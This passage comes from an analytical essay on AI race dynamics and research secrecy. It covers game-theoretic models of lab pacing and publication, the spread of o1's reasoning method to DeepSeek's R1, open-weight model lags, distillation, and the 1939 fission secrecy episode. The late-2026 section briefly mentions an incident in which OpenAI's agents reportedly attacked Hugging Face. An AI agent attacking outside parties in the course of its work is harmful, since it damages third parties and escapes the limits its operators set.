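At the lower figure, the hazard externality is the larger cause on average, so the claim that commercial rivalry drives most of the excess speed depends on the danger being very high. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that a figure conditional on a full-speed takeoff should be higher. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

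Two other simplifications probably matter. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, and each keeps the same research share throughout, so none can speed up in response to a rival.

Labs cannot publish in the main part of the model because their findings are private from the start. The three racing labs share nothing with one another, and they still finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. An agreement to stop publishing would therefore change nothing in this part of the model if each lab could still choose its speed.

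### One lab slows down

Gan's comparison of one restrained lab with a common rule holds one lab at a low research share and lets its two rivals choose their best responses:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, same share for all | One lab's part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
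| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Rivals slow a little in response to the lab's restraint, but with a smaller prize they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up. Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the restrained lab. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so their slowing accounts for about 4 points of the 18-point reduction.

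An 18-point fall is large if one takes the scenario seriously. But the lab that brings it about finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. A promise by all three labs to adopt the low share wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race.

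### Does openness slow the race or tighten it?

Gan also finds that if all three labs published their capability findings at once, they would work from one shared frontier and slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that openness tightens the race.

The result follows from each lab's incentive to do a little more research. When findings are private, extra research brings the lab's own arrival forward by the full amount, but the lab bears only a third of the added hazard. When findings are shared, the same research brings every lab's arrival forward by a third as much. The lab then gets a third of the time saved and bears a third of the hazard, so it weighs the two as the industry would. It also can't win the prize by going faster, because the others arrive at the same moment.

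Bostrom and Gan reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions:

- In Gan's ideal case nobody can be ahead. In Bostrom's argument somebody usually is, because labs have different hardware and data, but the lead is short. A short lead leaves labs with something to race for and the leader with too little slack to pause.
- Bostrom valued secrecy because a careful leader could spend its lead on safety. Gan's labs are identical and never vary their safety effort, so no lab has a lead to spend, and secrecy can't have this benefit.
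- Bostrom expected openness to bring more teams near the front, including reckless ones. Gan keeps the number of labs the same and has all of them fear the same hazard. If one of three labs thought the danger was negligible and kept half its computing power on research, the shared frontier would carry the other two along with it.

Gan's result is therefore a limiting case. If labs delay publication, each has a head start for the length of the delay, and part of the contest returns. Using Gan's odds, a six-month delay, the longest reported at Google DeepMind, would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to about 44%. If labs withhold some findings, they again have a private reason to speed up. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic labs publish. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would require keeping them from everyone else.

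Bostrom's argument seems to fit real labs better, since they publish late and in part and have different hardware. But it gives no reason to think that secrecy slows anyone who wouldn't otherwise have chosen to slow down.

### What happens when rivals can't see each other's progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would limit their own speed without outside enforcement. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

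What happens depends on λ, the rate at which racing brings disaster:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing. A firm that races forever can guarantee itself the payoff from joint racing whatever its rival does, and the danger is too small to make that worse than pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing isn't stable. A firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.
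- In between, both outcomes are stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to respond to restraint with restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The danger level is 0.9. Firms that start level and pace together each get 0.40, measured against their current profit, while firms that race get 0.345. A firm with a slight lead that slows until its rival catches up, but whose rival then keeps racing, gets 0.340. In this example, acting alone lowers a firm's payoff slightly and acting together raises both firms' payoffs considerably, but neither firm can reach the better outcome just by slowing first.

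Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the danger stays at 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing stops being stable. To the extent that publishing safety methods speeds up safety research everywhere, this is a reason to keep publishing them while withholding capability methods. However, Fudenberg and Koh treat g as given and don't model publication.

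They also consider hidden progress. Suppose a firm keeps a new model internal for a time L, and its rival sees the model only once it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. With the numbers above and a constant danger of 0.9, their formula gives a cheating firm a payoff of 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if L is 0.3 and 0.410 if L is 1. Honest pacing gives 0.40, so cheating is the better choice once L is longer than about 0.6. The unit of time is abstract, so this doesn't convert into months. If the danger is above the upper threshold, pacing is sustainable however long the delay.

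In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding capabilities makes the race harder to stop, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes the race safer. The results differ mostly because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond, so seeing a rival's progress lets them punish cheating. Frontier labs release models every few months and react to one another's releases, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better.

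Rivals are less willing to slow down when they don't know how capable a lab's models are. A lab can reveal its models' capabilities without revealing its methods, so labs that want both secrecy and a slower pace could withhold their training recipes but promptly report their internal models' test results.

### Why the lab behind is the one that opens

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the choice to publish. Each lab decides whether to open its AI model or keep it closed. Opening brings bug fixes and improvements from outsiders and makes recruitment easier, but it also helps rivals. In the model, each lab cares only about its position relative to its best rival.

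If lab i opens its research, it gains δᵢ from the community and each rival j gains Δᵢⱼ. Lab i opens only if δᵢ exceeds the rise in its best rival's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6. If the follower opens, it gains 2 from the community and the leader gains 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.5. If the leader opens, it also gains 2, but the follower gains 4, so the gap shrinks to 2. The follower therefore opens and the leader stays closed.

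Mladenovic and colleagues infer that when every lab is closed, labs well behind the leaders have a reason to disclose their research. This depends on the plausible assumption, which they don't test, that leaders learn little from laggards. IBM's openness is consistent with the inference, though the company may have had other reasons.

The payoffs in this model don't account for danger, so a lab would publish a hazardous method as readily as a harmless one if doing so gained it ground. The greatest risk to an agreement among leading labs to withhold a method would therefore come from a lab that is behind.

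### When one publication is enough

In all the racing models, a lab that holds back alone may achieve little because its rivals keep going. Withholding research can also fail because a single lab publishes. When any member of a group can act alone, someone becomes more likely to act as the group grows, even if no member becomes less careful. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

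If n labs each know a dangerous method and each independently publishes it with probability p, all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five labs that each publish with probability 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

| Labs that know the method | Each publishes with probability 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
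| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |

If each of five labs independently has a 10% chance of publishing a method, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If one lab commits to silence, the probability falls to 34%, about a sixth of the reduction that silence from all five would achieve. The probability is higher if one lab is behind and has a reason to publish. If that lab has a 50% chance of publishing and the other four stay at 10%, the method gets out 67% of the time. If all five labs face the same 10% chance every year, the method has a 79% chance of getting out within three years.

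Labs acting separately can publish harmful research even when none of them is careless or publishes by accident. Suppose publishing a paper would do 1 unit of net harm, and each lab's estimate of its value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A lab publishes if its estimate is positive, which happens 16% of the time. If five labs decide separately, at least one publishes 58% of the time, because the most optimistic lab effectively makes the decision. If the five averaged their estimates and followed the result, they would publish about 1% of the time, or 3% if they used a majority vote instead.

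The group's decision rule also matters. If a paper would do 1 unit of good, averaging the labs' estimates still gets it published 99% of the time. But if any one lab can veto publication, the paper appears only 42% of the time, because the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic lab decides for everyone.

These calculations assume that the labs decide independently, which they probably don't. They hire each other's staff, read the same evidence and have similar commercial reasons not to publish. If all five always made the same decision, the chance that at least one publishes would be 10%, as with a single lab. If they shared a decision half the time and decided independently otherwise, it would be about 25%. So the 41% figure is close to a worst case for five labs that each publish 10% of the time.

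Correlated decisions also make agreement less useful. Averaging five labs' estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel. If all the labs rely on the same mistaken safety test, they will make the same mistake, and comparing notes won't reveal it. An outside reviewer with different evidence would then help more than a sixth lab with the same evidence.

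## What happened after individual labs stopped publishing?

Since 2019, frontier labs acting individually have withheld different kinds of research for different reasons. OpenAI and Meta later reopened in part.

### OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

The first restriction to attract much attention concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it wouldn't release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. By May it had moved to what it called a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model, and the next version was about a quarter of the full size. OpenAI also let selected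 research institutions study the full model.

OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 but described how it had built the model, so other groups could make their own. The Verge (2019) reported that some had done so by November, when OpenAI released the full version and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It is hard to tell whether the nine-month restriction prevented any harm, since the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI thought the process worth repeating, partly because it had helped the company anticipate malicious uses.

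Rivals didn't follow when individual labs stopped publishing. Google published several hundred AI studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the training details, which went much further than the GPT-2 restriction. The company now cited competition as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely.

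Google also tightened its publication rules in 2023, for a more commercial reason. The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change, that Google's researchers could publish a paper only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business says this was partly because Google feared that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Google would have had that reason to restrict publication even if OpenAI had described GPT-4 in full.

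### Google DeepMind in 2025 and Meta in 2026

Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules of 2025, reportedly meant to protect its competitive edge, required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Sherwood News noted that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models. That is harder to justify as protecting a technical lead, since rivals can't build anything from knowing that Gemini performs poorly at a task.

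If Google published less in order to gain a lead, there is little sign that it has one. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes Google's lab as having recently lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Staff departures and a dispute over defence contracts may explain much of these setbacks, and Google might have fallen further behind had it published more.

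Meta stayed open longest among the large American companies. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that open models protect privacy, benefit from outside scrutiny and let Meta draw on other people's improvements. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that new safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which customers could use but not download. Epoch AI reported that, before the launch, Meta had said it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, according to the Hindustan Times.

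Safety may well have influenced Meta, but so may its position in the race. Its open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Muse Spark was much closer to the front. It scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, compared with 155.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and 157.7 for the strongest version of GPT-5.4. Meta released its weights when it was far behind and stopped when it had nearly caught up. This is what Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts, since a lab near the front has more to lose by helping its rivals.

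### Late 2026: closed reports and an open metric

Disclosure to outside evaluators has also become contentious. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic said that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, but that evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information. It had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although the researchers said their main findings remained. More than 200 scientists signed a letter asking for independent evaluation.

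A month later OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Labs normally guard this number, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text outside its training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from e^(−0.99), or 37%, to e^(−0.76), or 47%.

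Pachocki acknowledged that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought a shared safety measure was more urgent. He wants labs to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better, a proposal about pacing rather than withholding research.

OpenAI's figures disclose its position but not its methods, although they give a hint about where its gains came from. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the initial prediction stage, and that prediction has started to improve quickly again. A rival could use that to decide where to spend its money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that comparable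 figures from other labs are not available.

### Did transparency fall across the industry?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in 2023, after the GPT-4 report. Its average score was 37 that year, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 21-point rise in 2024 suggests that GPT-4 did not set off a general retreat from transparency, which should have lowered the score that year.

Much of that rise came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the project's researchers scored only what was already public. In 2024 they asked each company for a report, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The 2025 fall is also hard to interpret because that year's index had new questions and companies. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score considerably higher, and several didn't write one in 2025.

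| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who gathered the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The index team |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The index team |

Mistral's drop may therefore partly reflect a decision not to take part. Meta did submit a report, but its score still fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among the six companies assessed in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta still offered its flagship model for download at that point, so it had become much less forthcoming about its models well before Muse Spark.

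New questions can't explain all of the decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It no longer did so in 2025, although its overall score rose.

The index covers what companies disclose about their flagship models, so a paper that DeepMind delayed for six months wouldn't change Google's score. Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026 found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), relaying an Axios report.

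The big American labs did start publishing less, but slowly and at different times. Google had its own commercial reason, and Meta waited until three years after GPT-4. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. The labs seem to have acted in parallel, with little evidence that one lab's restrictions led another to follow.

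### From o1 to R1

The best-known test of how long a lab's secret lasts began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that performance improved with more of this training. But it withheld the detailed method and hid the raw reasoning from users.

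In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way, and published its weights and a paper on the method. The method centers on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same maths or coding problem several times, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation.

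Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempt and less likely to reason as it did in the others. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning for the model to imitate, although DeepSeek added some worked examples to make R1's output easier to read.

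DeepSeek seems more likely to have rediscovered OpenAI's method than to have obtained it through a leak. It had published the training algorithm GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 came out, so it already had an important part of the method. It learned from OpenAI's announcement that training long reasoning with rewards was worth a large investment. This doesn't rule out help from o1's outputs or from somebody who knew OpenAI's method.

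There are several ways to measure how long o1's secret lasted:

- R1 appeared four months after o1's launch, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so the method stayed secret for longer than that.
- Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, the secret barely delayed a well-funded lab at all.
- R1 didn't fully catch up on WeirdML, a test that asks models to solve unusual machine learning problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go so far as to claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

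The method can therefore spread before a rival's product is equally good. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, so DeepSeek got close despite the gap in computing power.

DeepSeek's paper mattered more to everyone else than OpenAI's decision not to publish. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some began building such models only after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's paper made the method available to all of them, as in the earlier example of three labs that each discover the same technique.

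### Other secrets, shorter and longer

AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner case, because DeepMind published the details and outsiders could compare its system with theirs. The academics who built a competing system, RoseTTAFold, knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. Their paper and DeepMind's came out on the same day in July 2021. On a standard measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, so knowing the broad design was enough to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The missing details probably explain some of the remaining gap, but RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate.

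GPT-4 took longer to match. More than a year passed before Llama 3 405B did it, but few companies had the computing budget to build a model on that scale, so secrecy doesn't explain all of the delay. Methods also improved in the meantime, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI's 2023 recipe was probably not worth copying. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, scores 133 on Epoch's index against 126 for the original GPT-4, and took about a sixth of the computing power to train.

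### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took an average of three months to match closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025, and trailed them by an average of about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it estimated a delay of four months and a gap of 8 points.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The number of days since then is that day's lag, and Epoch averages the lags over the period. Because the scores are uncertain, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

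That is a generous standard. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher raises the average lag from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November. On the strict count, Kimi was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew until a better open model appeared. The choice of standard changes the estimate by two months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

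Newer measurements of specific skills mostly show longer lags:

| What the test measured | When published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, generous standard | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability, strict standard | May 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
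| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The July figure comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the lag on its tests was shrinking. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

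All of these could be underestimates, partly because closed labs don't release everything they have. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, some outside companies that host open models run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference on private tests.

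The lag may also vary with the stage of a technology. Cloutier and colleagues compare the gap across successive eras of frontier models, and the jump to reasoning models fits a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead and rivals then reverse-engineer the advance. A lab deciding whether to publish its newest idea would care more about the lag just after a breakthrough than about the average, which hides this variation.

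### Staff, theft and copied answers

Rivals can also learn a lab's methods by hiring its employees. Researchers sometimes move to labs that are behind, as some have from OpenAI to Mistral, but they also move from universities to the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably spread methods faster among the leading American labs than to China.

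There is less public evidence about theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. Also in 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. Neither account tied the stolen material to a particular rival model, though more skilled thefts would be less likely to become public.

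Training on a rival's answers, which the industry loosely calls distillation, leaves more traces. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and some labs now act together against it. Anthropic alleges at least 10 million exchanges by MiniMax. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to teach R1's skills to smaller models.

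DeepSeek's experiment gives an idea of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. On a difficult school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. Of the models trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed by several times, but probably not ten times. A lab that copies answers still needs to do its own trial-and-error training for its model to reason well across many kinds of task.

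Distillation matters for judging secrecy because a rival could use it to match a model without learning how its developers built it. Restricting access to the model makes such copying harder. In 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, though it did so because the model could find serious security flaws rather than to prevent copying.

### What Chinese labs publish

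Since 2025, Chinese companies have released most of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have repeatedly released the weights of their best models, and some of their licences have become looser. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) as restricted in how people may use it and V3.2 (December 2025) as unrestricted. Baidu, which had committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. So rivals have copied openness too, and one company's influence on another is clearer here than in the American closures.

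Labs that release their model weights are not equally open about everything else. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points on the 2025 transparency index, below Google and OpenAI in some respects and far below IBM. DeepSeek explains its algorithms in detail but discloses much less about its data.

Some Chinese companies have begun to withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba still publishes many of its Qwen models, but since mid-2024 it has kept its best ones for paying customers, including Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026. 01.AI released the weights of Yi-34B in 2023 but offered the larger Yi-Large only as a service in 2024. It is unclear whether Baidu kept to its new policy with ERNIE 5.0.

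Western labs also release weaker models openly and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and a closed model, GPT-5, two days later. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. A company can gain outside users and goodwill this way without giving away its best work.

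If followers are open mainly because they are behind, more Chinese labs will probably stop being open as they catch up. They also have more revenue to lose by giving their models away as those models improve. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its revenue.

### Separating secrecy from computing power

The short lag suggests that secrecy achieves little, but differences in computing power make it harder to interpret. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind GLM) combined. If followers with a tenth of the resources are only months behind, they must be getting good ideas from somewhere. They could be finding them independently, reading the public literature, training on other models' answers or learning leaked secrets.

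MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A company with a rival's complete training recipe would need fewer experiments, so the knowledge that spreads between labs is probably incomplete. Rich labs also learn from poorer ones, especially those that publish, so some of this spread doesn't narrow the gap between them.

A follower also needs time to train its model, however much it knows. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration. If the follower starts only when the leader's product comes out, it has about one month to work out the method on the four-month estimate, and about three on the six-month estimate. This matches the range in the earlier example, where secrecy had to add between one and three months to a leader's lead for the leader to be able to pause for three months. But a follower can begin training before the leader's launch,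 and a rival with as much computing power as the leader might need less time for everything, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much secrecy adds to a lead.

Nobody can know what would have happened if the labs had published. If OpenAI had described o1 fully, R1 might have appeared in November 2024, or it might have appeared when it did. The average lag of open-weight models stayed at around three or four months while Google and OpenAI became more secretive. Secrecy may have achieved little, or it may have slowed the followers while better distillation and more computing power sped them up by about the same amount.

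The known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders hear about a secret method when somebody reproduces it and publishes, as DeepSeek did, or when a company goes to court. A useful method that a lab found in 2023 and no rival has found since would be missing from this history, except perhaps as an unexplained part of that lab's lead.

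## Has a scientific field ever agreed to stop publishing?

Nuclear physicists tried and failed to agree to stop publishing on fission in the spring of 1939. A year later, American physicists set up a voluntary system that stopped nearly all publication on the subject in the United States, well over a year before the country entered the Second World War. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Katja Grace's study of Leo Szilard, the physicist who started the effort, and whether his example held lessons for advanced AI.

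### Szilard's proposal

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy. If it also releases more neutrons, these can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Nazi Germany for England, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935, according to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

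Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

By mid-March their group had found that each fission releases about two neutrons. A chain reaction would continue only if, on average, at least half of those neutrons split other nuclei, which looked barely possible. The true value is about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so only 40% must do so. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi believed that publication was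 basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) led the only other group doing similar experiments. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

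Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

### Why the Paris group published

Joliot's group had already reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases some neutrons. Szilard had written to Joliot in early February that he might later cable to propose secrecy. Fermi wrote two days later and didn't mention the idea. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the plan.

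Weart found several reasons why they also rejected the March proposal:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The French doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.
- If other groups published first, the French could lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb.
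- They expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- American physicists seemed to be publishing already. A news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons, and it later wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work. The Washington neutrons were a harmless side effect, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

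*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, attributes Joliot's refusal to a slightly different cause, a letter in the *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, Joliot thought the Americans had already broken the silence.

Szilard cabled that the Washington result was harmless, but Joliot answered that he favoured publishing now. Szilard had argued earlier that if Columbia withheld its results anyway, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read his results and he couldn't read Columbia's. Columbia never tested this. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers were published.

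On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. At 3.5, only 29% of neutrons would need to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction, so many physicists began to take the possibility seriously. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research. This was an instance of the unilateralist's curse, even though only two groups were measuring the crucial number, because one group's refusal to withhold its results was enough to make the number public.

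### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral observing the committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

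Szilard was already holding back research one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that predicted, in effect, that a reactor could make plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Pegram also asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon was the obvious candidate. German scientists later measured its absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project had other problems, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He describes its scientists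 as divided and says their leading theorist asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum.

In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, control publication. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about, and he usually circulated them to a subcommittee of physicists before telling the editors whether to print. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect eventual publication, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Breit recalled in an interview (AIP, *Gregory Breit*, 1975) that some colleagues were sceptical, and that he named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

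Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. The system later expanded to other defence research. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year.

| | Szilard's plan, spring 1939 | Breit's plan, summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A few physicists, mostly refugees | A committee of the National Research Council |
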